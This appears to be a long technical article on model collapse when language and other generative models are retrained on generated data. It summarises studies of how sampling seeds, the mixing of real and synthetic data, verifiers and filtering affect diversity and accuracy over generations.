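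In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Changes could therefore pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

Researchers measured the variety of 50 grammatical constructions as entropy, which falls as the text relies on fewer of them. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence patterns.

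Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation, rare forms such as "wrung" were being replaced by regular ones such as "wringed", while "went" lasted until the tenth. Sampling noise alone would rarely cause this, because the probability that a form eventually replaces its alternatives by chance equals its original share. Since almost nobody writes "wringed", "wrung" would nearly always replace it. The consistent shift towards regular verbs suggests a bias in the models.

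Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For LLaMA-2, the score improved from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who tested only the first few generations could mistake the start of collapse for progress.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the models' biases from those of the sampling settings, since the main runs used a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens. At a temperature of 1.0 the score still rose and fell, but it peaked in the fourth generation, while at 0.5 it peaked in the second. Lower temperatures therefore seem to speed up the process without being its only cause. Guo and colleagues describe the link to human language as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

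### Random numbers replayed between generations

Some rapid collapse comes from an ordinary implementation choice, fixing the random seed. The seed is a number that determines which random draws a program makes, and researchers often fix it so that others can repeat their experiments. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a fixed seed in vLLM, a program for running language models, can make a chain of models collapse within three generations.

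To choose a token, vLLM makes one random draw x for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token whose probability is largest relative to its draw. If a developer gives a whole batch one seed, every text receives the same draws at the same position. A token with a very small draw then wins in many unrelated texts at once. For a token with probability p, the share of texts in which it wins is about

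$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

A token with a probability of 10% and a draw of 0.05 is chosen in about 64% of the texts. If the next model learns to use it 64% of the time and the token gets the same draw again, its share rises to about 97%. A real model wouldn't learn the new share so completely in one round, but the token's share would still rise each time.

Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing the draws within a batch from the effect of replaying them in each generation. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations in two small StableLM models. Both models scored at least 0.98 before any training on their own output.

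| Random draws | 1.6B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every text, replayed each generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Same for every text, new each generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Different for each text, replayed each generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Different for each text, new each generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and replaying caused the rapid collapse. This happened in seven models from five families, but not at a temperature of 0.7. Most of the results come from a single chain of models.

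Some of the damage remains after the seed changes. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, the collapsed 1.6-billion-parameter model recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still began with the phrase that had filled every text before the change. Using a separate seed for each text from the start prevents this.

Liu and Han found the same seed pattern in a published study that trained Gemma-2-27B on its own output, which could affect how researchers read earlier experiments. In one round of the study's released data, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't know how much this affected the study's results. Replayed draws probably don't explain the jackrabbits, since beam search normally uses no random draws.

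Without replayed draws, the slower problems remained. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested drifted gradually. The other three became incoherent within three generations, and one of them produced long runs of brackets and punctuation. Nearly all the four-word sequences in these three models' output were still unique, so a measure of variety can miss collapse completely.

### Diversity collapse and overfitting

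The reward caused the diversity collapse in R-Zero's question generator. Such a collapse can happen within a single training run, and returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes it. Model collapse does not require a reward, and the loss is in the data, so a fresh model trained on the same data has it too. Guo and colleagues and Liu and Han both found this when they restarted from the original weights in every generation.

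A generator that has become repetitive will pass its repetitiveness on to any successor trained on its output. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the losses of diversity happening now more pressing than catastrophic forms of model collapse.

Model collapse can happen without overfitting, which means learning the chance details of a training set so closely that the model does badly on new examples of the same kind. The bell curve has little room to overfit, since only two settings are fitted to 100 numbers, but it still narrows. Overfitting can make collapse worse, because an overfitted model may give high probability to text unlike anything in the original data, and that text then enters the next training set.

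A developer can distinguish overfitting from a loss of information about real text by testing a student on new text from its teacher as well as on real text. Suppose the teacher has a perplexity of 30 on real text, and its student has a perplexity of 20 on the student's training text, 21 on new text from the teacher and 35 on real text. The student has learned the teacher's output well, with little overfitting, but has lost some of the teacher's information about real text. If the student's perplexity on new text from the teacher were 40 instead of 21, overfitting would be the more likely problem, and the developer would need a further test to establish whether the student had begun to copy individual texts.

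## How much real data prevents collapse, and how to mix it in

In most of the experiments where models degraded, researchers replaced the data at each generation, so each new model trained only on its predecessor's output. A developer can instead accumulate it, keeping all the earlier data and adding each generation's output.

### Replacing and accumulating

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in linear regression, where a model learns how much weight to give each of several inputs when predicting a number, such as a house's price from its size and age. The first model learns from T real examples. It then predicts an answer for each of the same inputs, and the researchers add random noise to these predictions, like the noise in the real data, to make the next batch of T examples.

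If V is the first model's average squared error on real data, the error of the nth model is

$$\text{replace: } nV \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } V\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}V \approx 1.64\,V$$

By generation 10, the error is 10 times V under replacement and 1.55 times V under accumulation.

The sum comes from the share of the data that each new batch makes up. A model fitted to one batch alone would learn the weights of the model that wrote the batch, plus a fresh random error e. Under replacement these errors simply add up, and since they are independent, n of them give an average squared error of nV. Under accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data. The rest is the data that gave the previous model its weights w, so the new weights are

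$$w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(w_{n-1}+e_n\right) = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Dividing an error by n divides its square by n², so the tenth batch adds only V/100.

Part of the benefit of accumulating data comes from having more of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but generating n times as much new data in generation n, to match the size of the accumulated set. The error then grows roughly as V(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which has no upper limit.

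| Generation | Replace | Replace with a larger synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By generation 100, the original examples make up only 1% of the accumulated data, yet the error barely rises any further. It never falls below V, the error from retraining on the original examples alone, so in this setting accumulation makes generated data nearly harmless but doesn't make it useful.

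These results are averages over many chains, and an average may not show what happens in a typical chain, as with the narrowing bell curve. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved versions of them that hold for almost every chain. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds a condition for pipelines that first select which inputs to use. If the selection drops an input that matters, accumulating data afterwards doesn't repair the loss.

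### Accumulation in language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the same idea on four language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The original data was TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write as much text as the original set contained.

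Under replacement, loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation for every model size, and faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. By the eighth generation, the largest model produced the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, loss stayed level or fell, but those models also trained for more updates because their datasets kept growing. When the researchers gave the replacement models equally large synthetic datasets, loss still rose, but more slowly, as in the regression theory.

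Accumulation also kept the error of a model that generates molecular shapes roughly constant over eight generations. It worked less well for a model that generates faces, whose error still rose slowly. The faces kept broad features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an earlier image experiment, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

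### When more data stops helping

Suppose nine in ten readings of a room's temperature are accurate on average, and the tenth comes from a thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high. The overall average is 0.2 degrees too high, and taking more readings in the same proportions doesn't help. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a similar result for linear regression. With n training examples, d inputs and a synthetic share p, the error on real data is approximately

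$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

σ² is the variance of the noise, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic source's answers and the correct ones, excluding noise. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c².

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause this. The formula also implies a very low floor in that case, because the share is squared. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 10% share puts the floor at 0.01, and the first term reaches that level with 100 examples per input. A 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, which the first term reaches only with 10,000 examples per input.

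Generated data can still help a developer who has little real data. Suppose the real examples alone give an error of v, and the developer adds equally noisy synthetic examples until they make up a share p. The error becomes v(1 − p) + p²c², which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{v}{2c^2}$$

If v and c² are both 0.1, the best synthetic share is 50%, and the error falls from 0.1 to 0.075. With a hundred times as much real data, v is 0.001 and the best share is only 0.5%. A half-and-half mix would then make the error about 25 times as large. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the error floor unless their weight falls towards zero as the dataset grows.

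The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on another collection of model-written children's stories, had it write new ones from the same prompts, and trained models on mixtures of the original and new stories. The new stories slowed the models' improvement as training tokens increased. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they saw it level off only in much smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits.

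### The same result under two definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the most alarming predictions of collapse depend on unrealistic conditions. Leading developers keep their old data, collect more and try to improve its quality. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means.

A team led by Sina Alemohammad repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces together with generated ones. A standard measure of error in the images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve the word for error that grows without limit, so they took the same chart as evidence that accumulating real and generated data avoids collapse.

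The π²/6 result divides the definitions in a similar way. The error stays bounded, so by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition there is no collapse. But it is higher than with real data alone, and adding more generated data never lowers it, which is close to what Dohmatob and colleagues call strong collapse. (Schaeffer and a co-author of the critique, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so the critique is not a neutral review.)

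Once the definitions are clear, the main disagreement is whether the errors in synthetic data shrink over time. Strong model collapse assumes a fixed c². If each generator is more accurate than the last, both c² and the floor fall, but the floor remains if every generator has the same bias. The theory also leaves out any information a teacher model has that the real data doesn't contain, so it can't explain all the gains from pretraining on rephrased text.

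### Whether one real example is enough

*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, June 2026) reported that tiny amounts of human data may prevent models from degrading. The article was based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which *Physical Review Letters* published in May 2026. The study covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In each round, the researchers fit the model to M of its own samples plus m samples from outside, and discard all earlier data.

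With no outside samples, the model ends up producing only a few of the original possibilities. In several of these models, a single outside sample per round prevents this, however large M is. But a model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. In the long run, the probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where q is the real distribution. For the mean of a bell curve with known width σ, this gives a typical error of σ/√(2m), the same as from averaging 2m real numbers. One real number per round therefore leaves the mean off by about 0.7 standard deviations. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 50 real numbers per round.

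Rare content needs far more real data. If the model must learn a separate probability for each outcome, the same formula implies that with one real example per round, an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is nearly absent most of the time. Keeping it close to its true frequency takes thousands of real examples per round.

In their paper, Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect of outside data depends on the model, and that large neural networks work in a very different regime. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states, more broadly than the paper, that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The university says the team has seen similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

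### Fresh real data that nobody has labelled

Web pages are rarely labelled as human-written or model-written, so a developer who collects new pages gets an unknown mixture of the two. Turgeman and Tirer studied this case by adding a mixed batch to the accumulated data in every generation and fitting a bell curve to all of it. If real data makes up any fixed share of each batch, the estimate converges to the truth. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly. With batches of equal size, a real share of 1/ln t in generation t shrinks slowly enough, but 1/√t shrinks too fast.

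How quickly the estimate improves depends on whether synthetic data is in the majority. If its share α is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, halving the error requires

$$2^{1/(2(1-\alpha))}$$

times as much data, which is 32 times at 90% synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times at 99%. In their calculations, a pool of a million samples that was 90% synthetic contained about 100,000 real ones but was only as accurate as roughly 100. Identifying the synthetic samples is therefore most valuable when they are in the majority.

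Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. With any share of fresh real pictures, quality stayed better than in the first generation. When the share of generated pictures was high, quality eventually stopped improving, which the bell-curve theory does not predict.

The theory also assumes that each model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, allow for a different sampling temperature. If training is perfect and data accumulates, the model's distribution θ over the possible outcomes changes as

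$$\dot\theta = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

where τ(θ) is the distribution it produces at its sampling temperature, θ₀ is the human distribution, and μ is the number of human examples added for each synthetic one.

In the earlier example of two words with shares of 90% and 10%, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 gradually removed the rarer one. If half of each new batch is human text, the rarer word's share instead settles at about 6.8%. If a tenth is human text, it settles at about 1.5%. Real data keeps the word from disappearing but doesn't remove the bias, whereas sampling at a temperature of 1 does.

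Marchi and colleagues use this equation to find a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. Earlier work measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between distributions, which can be misleading when there are many outcomes. Suppose one model spreads its output evenly over half of 10,000 outcomes and another does the same over the other half. The two models share no outcomes, but the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher-Rao distance, which is π/2, its maximum, for two models with no overlap, regardless of the number of outcomes.

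With this measure, the suggested ratio grows faster than n^2.5 for n outcomes, so doubling the number of outcomes calls for more than 5.6 times as much human data per synthetic example. But the theorem shows only that such a ratio is sufficient. For a fair coin at a temperature of 1, it calls for more than eight human tosses per synthetic toss, even though the equation converges to the human distribution for any positive μ in that case. The result shows that the earlier guarantee was weaker than it seemed, but developers can't use it to set a quota.

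### Models that learn from one another

A model's training data may also come from several other models, each with its own sources. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model or data source to every model that trains on its output. In each round, every learning model trains on new output from its sources and discards the old data. Collapse here means that a model's error is much larger than it would be if the model had trained on the same amount of real data.

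Sources that never change, such as a supply of real data or a frozen model trained on it, are stable. A learning model is unstable if it does not learn from any stable source, either directly or through other models. The theory predicts collapse for every unstable model and for every model that learns from one, directly or indirectly.

Suppose company A trains each new model only on its previous model's output, while company B trains on human text and on A's output. Even with the human text, B's model collapses too, because A's errors keep growing and B keeps training on them. If A adds fresh human text to every round, both companies' models remain stable. Proofs of this cover linear regression and a broad class of standard statistical estimators, and experiments include small image datasets, but nobody has shown it in a network of large language models.

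### Choices for a builder

Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that no deployed AI system has collapsed. Developers therefore have to plan without a real failure to learn from.

Developers should keep the original human data unchanged and store each generation's output with a record of the model and sampling settings that produced it. Accumulation has better support than the other choices here because the theory and the experiments on small language models agree. However, the theorem assumes that every model trains on the whole archive, which is ten times the original size by generation 10, so it doesn't cover training on a fixed-size sample from the archive.

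**Whether to cap the synthetic share.** *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concluded from a simple statistical language model that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that developers must limit the amount of synthetic data even when they add real data. No experiment has established a safe limit for repeated training of large language models. If a developer can't tell real from synthetic text, keeping the synthetic share of each new batch below one half is a reasonable precaution, but that threshold rests on theory alone. The formula v/(2c²) is also only theoretical, and a developer can at best estimate c². Improving the generated data also helps, since halving the typical size of its errors lowers the floor as much as halving the synthetic share.

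**How to count data of unknown origin.** Suppose a new batch is 40% licensed human text, 30% generated text and 30% recent web pages. The synthetic share is between 30% and 60%, depending on how much of the web text is generated. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that Pew, a research organisation, found signs of AI writing on over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT came out. If a third of the web text in this batch is synthetic, the total is 40%, but a cautious developer would assume 60% and replace some of the generated text with human text. No experiment has tested this precaution.

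Detection tools may narrow the range. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated, and proposes a detector that examines rare content instead of averages. The network theory suggests that companies buying data from another company ask whether the model that wrote it still receives real data, though this advice also rests on theory.

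**What to measure each generation.** Before the first generation, a developer should set aside a test set of real text and keep it from every teacher and student model. Average loss on this set can hide a decline on rare facts and constructions, so those need their own scores. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list other warning signs, including lower entropy, fewer distinct phrases and rising probabilities for already common tokens. They suggest setting thresholds at which the developer returns to an earlier model. Measures of variety aren't enough, because incoherent text can be highly varied.

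To test for strong collapse, a developer can train small models on the mixture and on real data alone, each at two dataset sizes. If doubling the real data lowers the loss but doubling the mixture doesn't, the generated data is probably limiting progress. Zhang and colleagues propose using measurements of a single generation to forecast the chance that a rare category will fall below a set fraction of its original share within a given number of rounds, under different quotas of fresh real data. A developer could use this forecast to choose a quota before training a long chain of models, but would first have to show that it works for text.

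## Choosing which generated examples to keep

Besides mixing in human text, a developer can keep errors out of the next training set by discarding bad examples before the student sees them. The verifier is whatever selects the examples to keep. It makes the training set more accurate overall, without improving any single example, if it can tell right from wrong better than the generator can. This is often possible because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

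In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much good material a weak generator can produce. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, which an ordinary program can calculate exactly. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate that the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model often generated an accurate answer without rating it highest.

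### How a filter changes the odds

Suppose a generator is correct 40% of the time, and a verifier passes 90% of correct examples and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 examples, it passes 360 of the 400 correct ones and 120 of the 600 wrong ones. The developer keeps 480 examples, of which 75% are correct. In general, if p is the generator's error rate, φ the share of correct examples the verifier passes and ψ the share of wrong ones, then

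$$\frac{\text{correct kept}}{\text{wrong kept}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\phi}{\psi}$$

Here the filter multiplies the odds that an example is correct by 4.5, from 2 to 3 up to 3 to 1, so 75% of the kept examples are correct. A stricter verifier that passes 45% of correct examples and 10% of wrong ones has the same ratio, so it also gives 75% but keeps half as many examples. Adding a second verifier with the original rates and unrelated mistakes multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and raises the correct share to 93%.

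Filtering works less well if the verifier shares the generator's errors. Suppose half of the 600 wrong examples contain the same mistake, which the verifier also makes, so it passes 90% of those and 20% of the other wrong examples. It now keeps 360 correct examples, 270 with the shared mistake and 60 with other errors. Only 52% of the kept data is correct, and the shared mistake's portion of the data has grown from 30% to 39%. A model trained on this data would probably make that mistake more often than the generator did.

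### How good the verifier has to be

Feng and colleagues proved that training on filtered data succeeds if

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

The condition is that correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With a verifier that passes 90% of correct examples and 20% of wrong ones, the limit on the generator's error rate is 82%, so a generator that is wrong 60% of the time is good enough. Without a filter, the limit is 50%. The theorem covers questions with two possible labels, simple linear models and unlimited generated data. In that setting, the student classifies perfectly if the generator's error rate is below the limit and learns the labels the wrong way round if it is above.

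Real questions have many possible wrong answers, which makes the condition less strict. In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues used verifiers that passed every correct answer and a chosen share of wrong ones. With no filtering, a student trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator, which had trained on 200,000 real ones. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The student overtook the generator when the limit reached about 0.65, where the verifier still passes about 54% of wrong answers. Because the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, only about a third of the answers kept at that point were correct. A likely explanation is that wrong eigenvalues scatter around the truth and partly cancel. Errors from a shared misconception would not cancel, and they could outnumber the right answers on the affected problems even when the dataset as a whole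 looks sound.

More data can also worsen the effect of a flawed verifier. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a student with a weak verifier did best with around 10,000 examples and got worse with more.

### From proof checkers to self-review

A useful verifier makes different mistakes from the generator. Proof checkers such as Lean's are the most independent, because they apply fixed rules of logic whichever model wrote the proof. (They can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving, which is why self-play in Lean needed a guide model.)

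Program tests are just as independent, but they don't catch every error. A sorting program may pass every test and still crash on an empty list. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra generated tests exposed many wrong programs that the original dataset had labelled correct. Some of the new tests were faulty, and filtering at that stage removed 867 of 3,928 problems.

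A known answer is an equally external standard, but a program that compares only final answers does not check the steps. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling them in 36/64 gives 3/4 instead of 9/16. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) warns that solutions with correct answers but invalid steps enter the training set, and that the bad arithmetic compounds over rounds of training.

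It is hard to judge in advance how independent another language model is. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of human-written news summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A student trained on the eighth of its summaries closest to the human ones did better than one trained on the whole human-written set. A fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected Llama-2's summaries only about as well as chance. Llama-2's own selection did better, probably because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from and because most of the articles were new to it. Being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at verifying another model's attempts. Before training, a developer can estimate φ and ψ on a sample with known answers.

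A vote among a model's own answers removes scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that harder problems usually drew more varied wrong answers. But on some problems, the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, so a vote would keep it.

### Four rounds of keeping only correct answers

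*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by known answers over several rounds. Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, wrote ten solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, and a program discarded those with wrong answers. Costello and colleagues kept at most one solution per problem, fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of them, and had the new model write the next set, which completely replaced the previous one. They repeated the process with the 9-billion-parameter version.

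| Round | 2B, one attempt | 2B, any of 20 attempts | 9B, one attempt | 9B, any of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | – | – |

Neither model collapsed, although replacing the data degrades models trained on unfiltered data. But every round included real problems and real answers, and there were only four rounds. Two thirds of the smaller model's gain came in the first round, and some of that may have come from learning the format, since an answer counted only if its format also matched. The third and fourth rounds each added about four correct answers on a 500-question test.

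The share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed after the first round, so the later rounds mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on 6,000 human solutions led to fewer problems solved in one attempt than training on 6,000 of the model's own (44.0% versus 51.6%), but more solved within 20 attempts (85.6% versus 81.0%).

Programming gains were small. Given 50 attempts at each of 140 competition problems, the 2-billion-parameter model solved 8 at the start, 13 after two rounds and 11 after four.

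*daVinci-Agency* (2026) isolates the effect of filtering by holding the amount of data constant. GLM-4.6, a large open model, scored an average of 0.421 after fine-tuning on 1,181 filtered records of its own work on long tasks, and 0.205 after fine-tuning on the same number of unfiltered records.

### Five rounds of self-review

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) compared outside checks with self-review. They trained four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, for five rounds. In each round the current model wrote programs, a review rule selected 5,000, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. In one kind of self-review, the model scored 20,000 programs by how much more probability it assigned to the verdict "good" than to "bad", then trained on the top quarter. Another kind kept the programs most predictable to the model. The outside checks were a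 Python compiler and simple limits on repetition and length. None of the rules tested whether a program did what its prompt asked.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems with tests.

| Review | Accepted programs that ran | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.2 | 58.2 |
| None, round 5 | 33.4% | 4.3 | 8.2 |
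| Compiler, round 5 | 89.8% | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| Self-review ("good" or "bad"), round 5 | 32.0% | 12.2 | 7.1 |

Self-review did little to filter out programs that didn't run, the most basic fault. They made up two thirds of the programs it accepted, about the same share as without review. Song and colleagues proved that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the current model is likely to write, training goes exactly as it would without review. In that case, φ equals ψ in the odds formula.

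The paper also describes a "rubber-stamp" stage in which acceptance scores rise while correctness falls. Its tables don't show this for the "good" or "bad" rule, because that rule accepts a fixed 25% of programs in every round. This form of self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. Its MBPP+ results were erratic, and one model scored 6.6 with it, compared with 17.2 with no review.

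Every model ended below its starting point under every rule, including the compiler check, which can pass programs that compute the wrong thing. The share of programs that ran is probably too high. In a more detailed count, Song and colleagues counted programs that stopped only because a library was missing as having run, and 11% to 12% of compiler-checked programs ran cleanly.

Qwen's HumanEval+ score fell from 37.2 to 12.2 after one round with the compiler check, compared with a fall to 26.2 with no review. The sudden drop suggests that the fine-tuning itself did some of the damage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-review cannot replace an outside check, but weaker evidence about how quickly errors build up over generations.

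### Where an imperfect verifier leads

Outside verifiers have flaws too, and over many rounds those flaws determine what the models converge on. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate θ_c of the correct weights and accepts an example only if the answer is close to what θ_c predicts. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the models converge on θ_c even when it differs from the correct weights, and a stricter verifier only makes them converge faster.

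Suppose the true weight is 2.0, the verifier's estimate is 2.2 and the first model's is 1.9. If each round moves the model's estimate a fifth of the way to the verifier's, it reaches 2.01 after two rounds. A developer who saw this improvement would have no reason to stop, but after ten rounds the estimate is 2.17, further from the true weight than at the start.

A good verifier can still improve a generator a great deal. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits picked the most realistic tenth of that output. The generator's error on a standard measure fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images degraded severely, and with weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. The verifier's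 selections gave the generator much of the benefit of training on all 60,000 images.

### What filtering removes

Models fail more often on hard problems, so filtering for correctness also shifts the student's practice towards easier ones. If a dataset has equal numbers of easy problems with a 90% solve rate and hard problems with a 10% solve rate, ten attempts at each will leave about nine solutions per easy problem and one per hard problem. Every remaining solution is correct, but the hard problems' share has fallen from a half to a tenth. About 35% of the hard problems drop out altogether because all ten attempts fail.

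Keeping only correct answers also reduces variety among solutions to the same problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) took 16 answers per problem from a base model and measured how much they differed in content. On GSM8K, the average difference was 0.172 among all answers and 0.135 among correct ones. By the Vendi score, the correct answers amounted to only 1.7 distinct solutions. Part of this loss is harmless, because wrong answers differ in ways a student model shouldn't learn.

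Training on unfiltered examples can reduce variety more than training on filtered ones. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* tracked Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's outputs repeat one another more. It increased from 0.32 to 0.64 without verification, but only to about 0.40 when the developers checked final answers or took a majority vote.

### Keeping hard and unusual examples

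The simplest remedy is to limit the number of solutions kept for each problem. Keeping at most one correct solution per problem, as Costello and colleagues did, would raise the hard problems' share in the example above from 10% to about 39%. Yi and colleagues similarly kept the best tenth of the images for each digit separately, because easily drawn digits would otherwise have filled the training set, but their verifier still rejected harder-to-draw forms more often.

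A limit on how many examples to keep per prompt can be too tight. *MusaCoder* (2026), which presents a model that writes programs for graphics chips, first kept only the best verified program for each prompt. This reduced the variety of the model's output, so *MusaCoder* switched to a filter that preserves different implementations.

Developers can also generate more attempts at hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of 2, 10 and 100 attempts for three levels of difficulty. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding a solution in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

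More attempts help less if they are alike, and raising the temperature to vary them can make them much less accurate. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a temperature of 2.0 cut a small model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 21%. Adding random vectors to the prompt changed the model's choice of first token even more but left accuracy at 73%. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) instead samples different approaches to each problem. In competitive programming and story planning, this gave better results than repeated attempts. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) also trains a model to give varied solutions, but tests only one round.

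More varied examples do not guarantee a better student model. In *SPARQ* (2025), a simpler method produced the best students on both familiar and new kinds of problem, even though other methods generated problems with more combinations of skills.

*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes a filter designed to stabilise repeated training directly. A small network learns from examples labelled good or bad, with an extra penalty whenever its selection fails to bring the next model's parameters closer to those estimated from the good examples. Han, Liang and colleagues report that this prevents collapse without larger datasets in simulations with simple models such as the bell curve. Their proof, however, assumes that random error shrinks to zero over the generations, which normally requires datasets to grow, though more slowly than without the filter.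 The labels also determine the target parameters, so biased labels would lead the models towards the wrong ones, as a biased verifier does.

### Detecting text of unknown origin

A developer collecting web pages may want to select them by whether a model wrote them rather than by whether they are correct. *SynthSentry* compares a collection of documents with a sample known to be clean. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly frequency drops from common word sequences to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They usually disagree less about generated text. The score is the collection's overall distance from the clean sample, adjusted for correlations between the measures.

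When the generator came from a model family not used for scoring, the detector ranked a generated document above a clean one 82% to 96% of the time. This is encouraging, but each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and no generator had more than 135 million parameters. Text from current leading models is probably much harder to detect. The paper also doesn't compare the detector with existing ones.

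The false alarm rate depends on how the developer sets the threshold. A naive threshold flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text instead of the intended 5%. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample lowered the rate to 4%, although most of that text came from templates rather than people.

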